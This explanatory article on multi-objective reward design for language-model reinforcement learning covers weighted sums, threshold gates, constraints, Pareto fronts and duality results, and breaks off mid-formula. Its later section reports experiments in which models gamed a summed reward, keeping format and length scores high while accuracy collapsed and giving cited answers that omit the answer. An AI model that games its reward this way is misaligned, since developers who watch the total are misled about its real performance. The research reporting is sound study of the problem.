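# Weighted sums and per-objective thresholds in training AI systems

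## What are the ways to combine several objectives into one training signal?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then learned from worked examples of good answers.

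People want a model's answers to be correct, safe, in the requested format and not too long. Each of these qualities is an objective with its own score, but reinforcement learning uses a single number as the reward. Developers therefore need a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule affects which failures reduce the reward.

### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it amounts to a rule for producing a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The number that training tries to raise is the reward, $r(x,y)$. For a policy that learns from its own fresh responses, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the update as

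$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big], \qquad g = r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y)$$

The factor after $g$ is the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ that would make the response more likely. The factor $g$ is a single number that sets how far to move the parameters in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $g$ is negative. It includes a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen earlier copy of the model. In this penalty, $d$ is the response's log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ scales the penalty.

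Because $g$ is a single number, training has to combine the scores for several objectives into one. Each training step updates the parameters once, so if a response did well on accuracy and badly on safety, the step can make that response more likely or less likely, but not both. Another option is to compute a separate update direction for each objective and merge the directions instead of the scores, though this can require a separate backward pass through the network for every objective. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested four methods of this type and five that merge scores.

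Many recent experiments on combining rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean reward, $m$, from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

The result is called the response's advantage, and it determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that response. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Suppose four responses earn 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards are compared only within the group, and 0.6 counts as good here because the other two responses earned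 0.2.

### Where the separate scores come from

Some scores come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human or AI judgements. The training data is usually pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, with a label showing which response was preferred. The network learns a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the differences between these scores are meaningful, so developers can't tell from a reward of 2.0 alone whether a response is good enough. To set a required level, they need a reference point.

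Other scores come from programs. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning, lists typical checks: whether a move is legal, whether an answer matches the known one, and whether a program compiles. These checks take little compute and are hard to dispute, but they work only for properties a computer can verify.

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and use a language model as the judge. For each criterion, the judge may return a yes or no, or a graded score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score, the log-probability the judge assigns to "Yes" minus the log-probability it assigns to "No". This score is positive when the judge finds a pass more likely than a fail, and it increases with the judge's confidence in a pass.

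Real training runs mix these sources. Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model, combined programmatic checks, learned reward models and a length reward with its own explicit weight, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call the list of a response's uncombined scores its reward profile.

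### The weighted sum

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

The technical literature also calls a weighted sum linear scalarisation. With GRPO, a standard approach is to add the weighted rewards and then normalise the total within the group, according to *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026). Fan and colleagues call the sum the default in rubric-based training.

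The reference point for rubric-based training is Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and label every criterion by importance. What they call explicit aggregation is a weighted sum: the judge gives each criterion $c_j$ a 0 or a 1, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

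with weights of 1.0 for an "Essential" criterion, 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall" (a common error that the response should avoid). Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Under their other scheme, implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric along with the response and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

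Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation did best overall in their medical and science experiments, and they describe fixed weighted sums as offering more control but being potentially brittle. Implicit aggregation is less transparent, however, because the judge gives a single rating without recording how it traded the criteria off against each other. With an explicit formula, anyone can work out how much a missed criterion lowered the score.

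The problem with a weighted sum is that a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. For example, suppose two answers to the same question are scored from 0 to 1 on accuracy and safety, and one gets (0.9, 0.3) while the other gets (0.6, 0.6). With weights of one half each, both total 0.6, but only the second answer reaches 0.5 on both objectives. If these are the two responses that earned 0.6 in the GRPO group above, both receive an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the unsafe answer as much as the adequate one.

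Changing the weights moves the exchange rate between accuracy and safety without abolishing it. With 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on accuracy, the (0.9, 0.3) answer drops to 0.48 and loses. But an answer at (1.0, 0.45) now totals 0.615 and beats (0.6, 0.6), although its safety score is still below 0.5. (There are also combinations of objectives that no choice of weights can select, a separate limitation.)

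The same loss of information occurs with more objectives. Yuan and colleagues point out that equal weights give the same reward to a correct but badly formatted solution to a mathematics problem, a well-formatted wrong one, and a response whose only merit is its length. Turning each score into a pass or a fail before adding doesn't help much. Explicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards* already does this, and a response can still miss an essential criterion and make up the points by meeting several optional ones.

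### Rules that limit compensation

A gate withholds some or all of the reward from a response that misses a required level, or threshold. In its plainest form it multiplies the weighted sum by a switch:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \ge \tau_i \text{ for every required } i\,] \cdot \sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the threshold for objective $i$ and the switch $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a version of this for models that answer questions about images. There the reward falls to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. A second switch does the same for gross faults of form, such as a response that loops or mixes languages. Above the gate the ordinary sum still ranks responses, so additional criteria matter only once the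 essentials are in place.

The strictest rule requires all criteria to hold. With $q_i$ equal to 1 when criterion $i$ holds and 0 when it fails, the reward is a product:

$$R = \prod_i q_i$$

*LANG* (2026), a method for training models to reason in several languages, combines its objectives into a single all-or-nothing reward. A response receives a reward of 1 if its reasoning and answer are in the language of the question, its format is right and its answer is correct. Otherwise it receives 0.

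Developers can also apply the product to part of a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts the criteria for a medical question into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it, and the reward is the sum of the weights earned. Meeting other criteria in the same group therefore can't make up for a missed one, but earning the weight of other groups can.

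A constraint applies to the policy's average instead of to each response. Safe RLHF, a method for training assistants to be both helpful and harmless, learns a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost $c$ for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its training problem as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

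The middle term penalizes drift from the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and responses. Training usually enforces the limit with a multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays within it.

The soft minimum sets no level at all. It gives most influence to the lowest scores without ignoring the rest. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) writes one version as

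$$S = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z - r_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an ideal score fixed slightly above 1, so $z - r_i$ is the shortfall on objective $i$, and the exponential magnifies the largest shortfall. As the setting $\mu$ approaches zero, only the largest weighted shortfall counts. As $\mu$ grows, the rule's ranking of responses approaches that of the weighted sum.

The two answers fare differently under each rule:

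| Rule | Accuracy 0.9, safety 0.3 | Accuracy 0.6, safety 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gate at 0.5 on both objectives | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both must reach 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average safety of at least 0.5 | 0.2 short, for other answers to make up | 0.1 to spare |
| Soft minimum, equal weights, $\mu = 0.1$, $z = 1.1$ | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The gate also changes the advantages GRPO computes for the group of four. If the remaining two responses score 0.2 on both objectives, they fail the gate as well, and the four rewards become 0, 0.6, 0 and 0. The adequate answer now has an advantage of about +1.73, while the advantage of the accurate but unsafe answer falls from +1 to −0.58, so training now makes that answer less likely.

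A related rule keeps the addition but bends each score first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract a reference score from each reward, apply the S-shaped function and take the logarithm before adding:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

After the transformation, gains well above the reference add little, while shortfalls below it keep their full weight. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given response, the sum of the transformed rewards equals the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them. One worked example compares a response with a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each of two properties with one whose chances are 45 and 99 per cent. The two tie exactly when the raw rewards are added, but adding the transformed rewards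 favours the balanced response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both properties. The experiments used a canned refusal as the reference for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, roughly the 85th percentile of the untrained policy's responses.

### A threshold on every response, or on the average

A gate and a constraint can set very different requirements even with the same threshold. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two prompts, where a response is safe if its cost is zero or less. The policy's response to one prompt has a cost of −10, and its response to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy satisfies a constraint that average cost stay at or below zero, even though half its responses are unsafe.

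A limit on average cost still allows compensation, but between responses instead of between objectives. Separating safety from helpfulness prevents an answer's helpfulness from offsetting its harm, but a very cautious answer to one user can still offset a harmful answer to another. Being safe on every response is therefore a stricter requirement than being safe on average. The difference also matters outside toy cases. Peng and colleagues started one of their training runs from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

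The effect of a constraint depends on what it averages. If it limits the share of unsafe responses to, say, 1 per cent, each failure counts once, and extra caution elsewhere cannot cancel it. The two-prompt policy would violate this limit, because 50 per cent of its responses are unsafe. The constraint still allows some failures, however severe, and does not control which users receive them.

Requiring safety on every response is much harder, since the policy can produce an enormous number of responses and training covers only a sample of them. To address this, Peng and colleagues replace the cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ before averaging, so that a safe response contributes zero however safe it is. In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5 and the average rises to 2.5. The very cautious response can no longer offset the unsafe one, and the average reaches zero only when no response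 is unsafe.

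## What can a weighted sum not express, whatever its weights?

A weighted sum cannot produce some balances between objectives, whatever its weights. A developer who dislikes the balance it produces may therefore be unable to get the right one by trying other weights.

### The Pareto front

Pareto dominance compares responses on several objectives without choosing weights. One response Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A response is Pareto optimal if no available response dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal responses. Moving from one point on the front to another always lowers the score on at least one objective.

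Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three are on the front, since each beats each of the others on one objective. With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on safety, their totals are

$$A: 0.1 + 0.9w, \qquad B: 1 - 0.9w, \qquad C: 0.5$$

A's total rises with $w$ and B's falls, and both equal 0.55 at $w = 0.5$. The higher of the two is therefore at least 0.55 at every weight, and C never has the highest total. A threshold of 0.4 on each objective rules out A and B and leaves C.

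Tuning the weight more finely doesn't help. The sum selects B at $w = 0.49$ and A at $w = 0.51$, so it switches from one extreme to the other without selecting anything in between.

A plot of accuracy against safety explains the jump. Responses with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. As the line slides outward, the last response it reaches has the highest total. C lies just inside the straight line from A to B, so a sliding line of any slope reaches at least one of A and B after it passes C. Specialists call a Pareto-optimal solution like C that no weights select "unsupported", as in the university lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models*.

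Engineering designers have long known that weighted sums can find points on every part of the front only when the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents of this kind. Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for why in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. They also explained that, even on convex fronts, evenly spaced weights usually don't produce evenly spaced solutions. For example, if C improved to (0.6, 0.6), it would win, but only for $w$ between about 0.44 and 0.56. A developer who tried eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would find C once and get A or B the other ten times.

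*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example of the same failure for policies that must commit to one option, and recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation instead. This rule, the limiting case of the soft minimum, picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal score of 1.1, that shortfall is 0.3 for C and 0.5 for A and B, so the rule picks C.

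### Mixing the extremes

So far the policy has been limited to one response. But language models generate text by sampling, so the same prompt can produce A on one occasion and B on another. A policy that gives each of them half the time averages 0.55 on accuracy and 0.55 on safety, which beats C on both objectives. If only averages matter, C isn't on the front at all, and a weighted sum should not select it.

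Mixing policies is a serious defence of the weighted sum, because it removes any dents in the set of achievable average scores. A mix of two policies has average scores on the straight line between the two policies' scores, so the set is convex. *Proof of fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong forum post, proves that if options can be mixed in any proportion, every Pareto optimum maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The achievable points form one convex set, and the points better than the optimum on every objective form another. These sets don't overlap, so a flat surface fits between them, and its tilt gives the weights.

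The same holds for tasks that take many steps. Researchers model these as Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), the achievable long-term returns in such a process form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that each corner of the polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that never randomises. Even if developers combine the average scores with a non-linear function, some mixture of at most $K$ Pareto-optimal deterministic policies is still optimal, where $K$ is the number of objectives, as long as improving any objective improves the result.

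*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear sums cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the front. This is correct for single responses and for policies that never randomise, but if a policy can mix freely and only its averages count, the front has no non-convex regions. The paper also objects that a high score on one dimension can mask a critical violation on another, and this objection doesn't depend on the shape of the front.

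### Turning a threshold into a weight

Defenders of weighted sums can also point out that a threshold on an average has an equivalent weight. Suppose a developer wants the highest average accuracy with average safety of at least 0.4. The best policy gives A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, for an average safety of exactly 0.4 and an average accuracy of 0.7.

Now drop the requirement and put a price $\lambda$ on safety instead, so that the reward is accuracy plus $\lambda$ times (safety − 0.4). The three responses earn

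$$A: 1 - 0.3\lambda, \qquad B: 0.1 + 0.6\lambda, \qquad C: 0.5 + 0.1\lambda$$

For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the best achievable reward is at least 0.7, because the constrained policy is still available and the second term doesn't reduce its reward. The best reward is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where A and B both give exactly 0.7. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest value and the best constrained value, and here it is zero because the policy can mix responses. If the policy had to commit to one response, C would give the best permitted accuracy, 0.5, but the lowest value would still be 0.7, leaving a gap of 0.2.

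Eitan Altman devoted a book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), to problems of this kind. In the general version, $V_0$ is the policy's expected return on the main objective, $V_i$ its expected return on objective $i$ and $c_i$ the threshold for that objective. The two values to compare are

$$P^* = \max_\pi V_0(\pi) \ \text{ subject to } V_i(\pi) \ge c_i, \qquad D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \Big[ V_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(V_i(\pi) - c_i\big) \Big]$$

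Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that $P^* = D^*$ if rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds every threshold. This wasn't obvious, because the problem isn't convex in the policy, and non-convex problems usually have a duality gap.

Their proof examines how the best value changes as the thresholds move. For any two settings of the thresholds, some policy has returns halfway between those of the two best policies. It therefore meets the thresholds halfway between the two settings and earns at least the value halfway between. This makes the curve of best value against threshold concave, so a straight line can touch it from above at any point, and the steepness of that line is the multiplier. In the example, raising the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the best average accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6. Accuracy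 falls by as much as the safety threshold rises, which is why the right multiplier was 1.

Weights and thresholds therefore trace out the same Pareto front of averages. Paternain and colleagues still consider thresholds much easier to specify, because a weight has no simple relation to the level the trained policy reaches. If A's safety score were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the right weight would change to 1.125, even though the developer would still require 0.4. A developer has to know the available trade-offs before choosing the weight, and usually learns them only by training.

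The theorem assumes that a policy can take any form, but real policies are neural networks with a limited number of parameters. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. They illustrated this with an agent on a grid that could reach its goal by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The error effectively vanished when they solved each weighted problem exactly. It grew when the agent had to treat larger blocks of the grid as a single location, and with very coarse blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

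A weighted sum has a more basic limit when a requirement must hold under conditions that nobody knows exactly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds and the policy must meet its requirement in the worst case. The duality gap in this problem is positive unless the two bounds coincide. A safety requirement that should still hold when conditions change between training and deployment is more like this problem than one with known probabilities.

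### What the average leaves out

The mixed policies beat C on average, but every response they produce fails one of the thresholds:

| Policy | Average accuracy | Average safety | Responses with at least 0.4 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| A and B equally often | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0% |
| A two-thirds, B one-third | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0% |

Under the second policy, half the users get an accurate but unsafe answer and the other half get a safe but mostly wrong one, so no user gets an answer as balanced as the average scores.

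No weights can correct this, because averaging the scores before or after weighting and summing them gives the same result. A policy that alternates between A and B therefore earns the same average weighted total as one that always gives a response scoring (0.55, 0.55). A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable would accept only the second policy.

A non-linear rule can tell them apart, but only if it combines the scores within each response before averaging. For example, a rule could count only the lower of the two scores. Applying it to each response gives C 0.5 and the half-and-half mix 0.1. If it is applied to the policy's averages instead, C still gets 0.5 but the mix gets 0.55, so the mix again scores higher. A developer who replaces the sum with a minimum therefore also has to decide whether to apply it to each response or to the averages.

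Whether the mix is acceptable depends on what the score measures. Averages work for a quantity that adds up across responses, such as computation, where a short answer frees resources for a long one, but they are much less suitable for safety, as the two-prompt example from Peng and colleagues showed.

If the scores are converted to passes and fails at a threshold of 0.4, A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1) and C becomes (1, 1). C now dominates both, so every sum with positive weights selects it, and no mix of A and B can match it. Weighted sums therefore cannot select C only when they use the original scores. The drawback of the threshold is that a score of 0.4 now counts as much as a score of 1.0. And if no available response passes on every objective, the sum again trades one failure against another.

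### A task that fixed weights cannot teach

Even if a developer cares only about averages, training on the weighted sum may not produce the policy they wanted, because a zero duality gap means only that two values are equal. At the right weight in the example, $\lambda = 1$, A, B and every mix of them earn the same reward. The two-thirds mix is therefore among the best policies, but so is always giving A, which has an average safety of 0.1. With GRPO, all the responses in a group containing only As and Bs would get the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the reward wouldn't move the policy towards the required mix. At a slightly lower weight the best policy always gives A, and at a slightly higher one it always gives B.

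*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which an agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$. One solution is to choose between the two permitted moves with equal probability at every step, which divides its time equally among the three places.

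Now replace the two requirements with weights. The agent earns 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. There are three main cases:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to $R_0$ whenever it can, which is half the time. The other half cannot provide a third for each of the remaining places.
- If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best by staying in that place for good.
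- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal, including those that never visit $R_2$.

The solution maximises the weighted reward only in the last case, when the reward gives the agent no information about what to do. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no fixed combination of these rewards can ensure the agent learns to meet the requirements.

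The result is consistent with a zero duality gap. At weights (1, 1), every policy earns 1 per step, and subtracting the two thresholds of one-third leaves one-third. This equals the share of time the best constrained policy spends in $R_0$, so the values agree as the theorem requires. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a weaker result about the policies themselves, that every constrained optimum maximises the weighted reward at the right multipliers. A policy that maximises the weighted reward need not be a constrained optimum, and in this example every policy maximises it.

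They expect such cases to be widespread. An ordinary decision process with one reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas constrained problems often have randomised solutions (they cite Altman's book for this). Whenever the constrained problem needs randomisation, the weighted problem must have several tied solutions, some of which may violate the requirements. Their solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent operates, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements over time, even if no single policy it uses does.

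Language-model training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which breaks the ties. The best policy is then one specific mix of responses, and some value of $\lambda$ will give the required average. But that value depends on the reference model and on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, and when the penalty is weak, a small change in $\lambda$ changes the mix a lot. If the reference model is equally likely to give any of the three responses and $\beta = 0.01$, lowering $\lambda$ from 1.02 to 0.98 raises A's share of responses from about 14 to 86 per cent.

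### Is a single number enough?

These limits have fed a broader dispute about whether a single number can serve as the goal of an intelligent system. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their examples include a squirrel that needs perception, planning and memory to keep its hunger down. They define reward as a scalar, or single number, and hold that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. In their view, multi-objective learning is a specialised formulation, and solutions to specialised problems usually don't generalise.

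Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is instead a special case of a list of rewards, where the list has one entry. They pointed out that linear weights miss solutions in dents of the front and that some preferences have no scalar representation. They also argued that keeping the objectives separate has practical benefits, because an agent that learns about each objective can adapt quickly when priorities change, and its developers can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. They accepted that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitation.

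The two papers partly address different questions. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which is about the abilities that emerge from pursuing some goal, from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals. A goal that no reward can represent is evidence against the reward hypothesis but little evidence against theirs. The reward hypothesis is the one that matters for a developer who wants a model to be both accurate and safe.

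The phrase "scalar reward is not enough" also combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that a weighted sum is insufficient, and the second is that any single number is. Response C establishes the first for single responses. But a gate produces a single number too, and it gives C a positive reward and A and B nothing. Adding the square roots of the scores also ranks C first, with 1.41 against 1.32 for A and B. The argument from dents, which Vamplew and colleagues give in a footnote, therefore counts against adding raw scores but doesn't show that a single number is insufficient.

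Showing that no scalar function suffices, linear or otherwise, takes a stronger example, and the standard one is lexicographic ordering. With safety first and accuracy second, this ordering always ranks the safer option higher, however small the difference, and uses accuracy only to break ties. Suppose a formula gave every pair of safety and accuracy scores between 0 and 1 a number that preserved this order. At each safety level, full accuracy would get a higher number than zero accuracy, leaving an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different safety levels could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more safety levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

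The proof assumes that scores vary continuously, but judges often score on a coarse scale. If both scores move in steps of 0.1, a reward of 11 times safety plus accuracy ranks single responses lexicographically, because one step of safety adds 1.1 and accuracy can add at most 1. This fails for policies, because their average scores can differ by less than one step. A policy with average safety 0.01 lower and average accuracy 0.5 higher would earn more under this reward, though a strict safety-first rule would reject it.

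Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, generalised such examples into a theorem. They define a task as a ranking of all policies based on their expected returns on several objectives, and prove that one reward, depending only on the current state and action, can reproduce the ranking only when the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexicographic ranking, ranking by the worst objective, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one objective once another has reached its threshold. They compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent whenever every member is.

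Responses A and B show why no single reward can express a threshold on average safety. Suppose the requirement is 0.4. Always giving A ranks lowest because it misses the requirement. Always giving B meets it with an accuracy of 0.1, while giving A two-thirds of the time and B one-third meets it with an accuracy of 0.7, so the mix should rank highest. Under any single reward, however, the mix earns two-thirds of A's reward plus one-third of B's, and this weighted average can't be higher than both rewards.

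How much this limitation matters depends on how a task is defined. Skalse and Abate also consider a weaker definition, under which a reward expresses a task if the desired policy is optimal for that reward. Such a reward always exists for a deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state, so the limitation largely disappears. They prefer the stronger definition because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason in the case of language models, because their training compares imperfect responses with one another throughout. The limitation still applies to the two-thirds mix under the weaker definition, because that policy is randomised.

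Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns risk. An agent might reasonably prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They show that, with the usual discounting of future rewards, no reward of the same restricted kind can express this caution across all possible sequences of events. Silver and colleagues use a broader framework, in which the reward can depend on the whole history of interaction, and this explains why what they wrote about risk-averse goals appears to contradict the theorem. A reward that takes account of what the agent has already accumulated can make the agent cautious. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method along these lines, which tracks the cumulative constraint in the agent's state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent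 has violated the constraint.

Skalse and Abate note an exception that closely fits language models. If the possible sequences of events branch like a tree and never rejoin, a reward at the end can be any function of the total. They consider this of limited use because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. Text generation has this structure because each new word extends the text so far. Developers also usually score the finished response, so they can use a gate, a product or a minimum as the reward, and any of these can express a requirement on each response. But if the requirement is on the policy's average and the best policy is a mix of others, no fixed reward on responses can rank the mix above every policy in it. Training then needs multipliers that change as it proceeds, or some other way to enforce the constraint.

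## Does training on a weighted sum hide failures in practice?

A weighted sum lets a model offset a failure on one objective with a higher score on another, but training won't necessarily produce a model that does this. With positive weights, a response that does well on every objective still scores highest, and training could in principle lead directly to such responses. In several experiments from 2026, however, the total score kept rising while something the developers wanted got worse.

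### A mathematics model that stopped solving problems

Yuan and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight responses to each problem. Every response received three scores between 0 and 1, which they added with equal weights:

- Accuracy was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.
- Format was 1 if the response consisted of a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer, and 0 otherwise.
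- Length was 1 for any response of up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond that it fell in a straight line to 0 at 3,000 tokens, the most the model could generate.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the reward, which came from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to its maximum of 2. The gain on those two scores was about four times the loss on accuracy, so a developer who watched only the total would have seen rapid improvement.

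Yuan and colleagues distinguish this from the usual kind of reward hacking, in which a model exploits an error in a score. Here all three scores measured what they were supposed to, and the problem came from adding them.

It began because the format score is easier to earn than the accuracy score. A model can earn the format score on every problem by learning one template, but it has to solve each problem to earn the accuracy score. Suppose that early in training, one of the eight responses is correct but lacks the required markers, three are wrong but well formatted, and four are wrong and badly formatted. If all are short enough, the first four earn 2 and the others earn 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces each of the three wrong, well-formatted responses as much as the one correct response.

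Responses then became much shorter. Responses of 200 and 2,000 tokens both earn a length score of 1, but a long solution may reach the 3,000-token limit before the model closes the answer block, and it then loses both the format score and the length score. A short answer with little reasoning avoids that risk but is usually wrong.

Once most responses are short, wrong and well formatted, recovery becomes difficult. Suppose seven of the eight are like this, and the eighth solves the problem in 2,900 tokens without the markers. The seven earn 2 each, while the correct one earns 1.5 (1 for accuracy and 0.5 for length). Its advantage is about −2.65, so training makes the only correct response much less likely.

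The sum still favours a correct, well-formatted and short solution, which would earn 3 in that group and have an advantage of about +2.65. But such solutions become rare. If every problem were equally hard, 9 per cent of groups would contain no correct response at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47 per cent at 0.090. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes both figures higher. In a group with no correct response, all eight responses get the same accuracy score, so it has no effect on their advantages.

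A similar shortcut appeared when Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one score for correctness and another for citations. In one example, the passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry that never mentioned him.

### Weights that follow the lagging score

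To counter this, Yuan and colleagues recalculate the weights during training. For each objective $i$ they keep running estimates of the average score $\mu_i$, its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and its latest change $\Delta_i$. From these they compute three factors, where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the $\mu_i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

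The softplus function, $\log(1 + e^z)$, is close to 0 when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. $S_i$ is therefore large when an objective lags behind the others, $V_i$ when its score varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_i$ when it is getting worse. The constants $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ set how strongly the weights react. The weight is the product of the three factors, rescaled so that the $K$ weights average 1:

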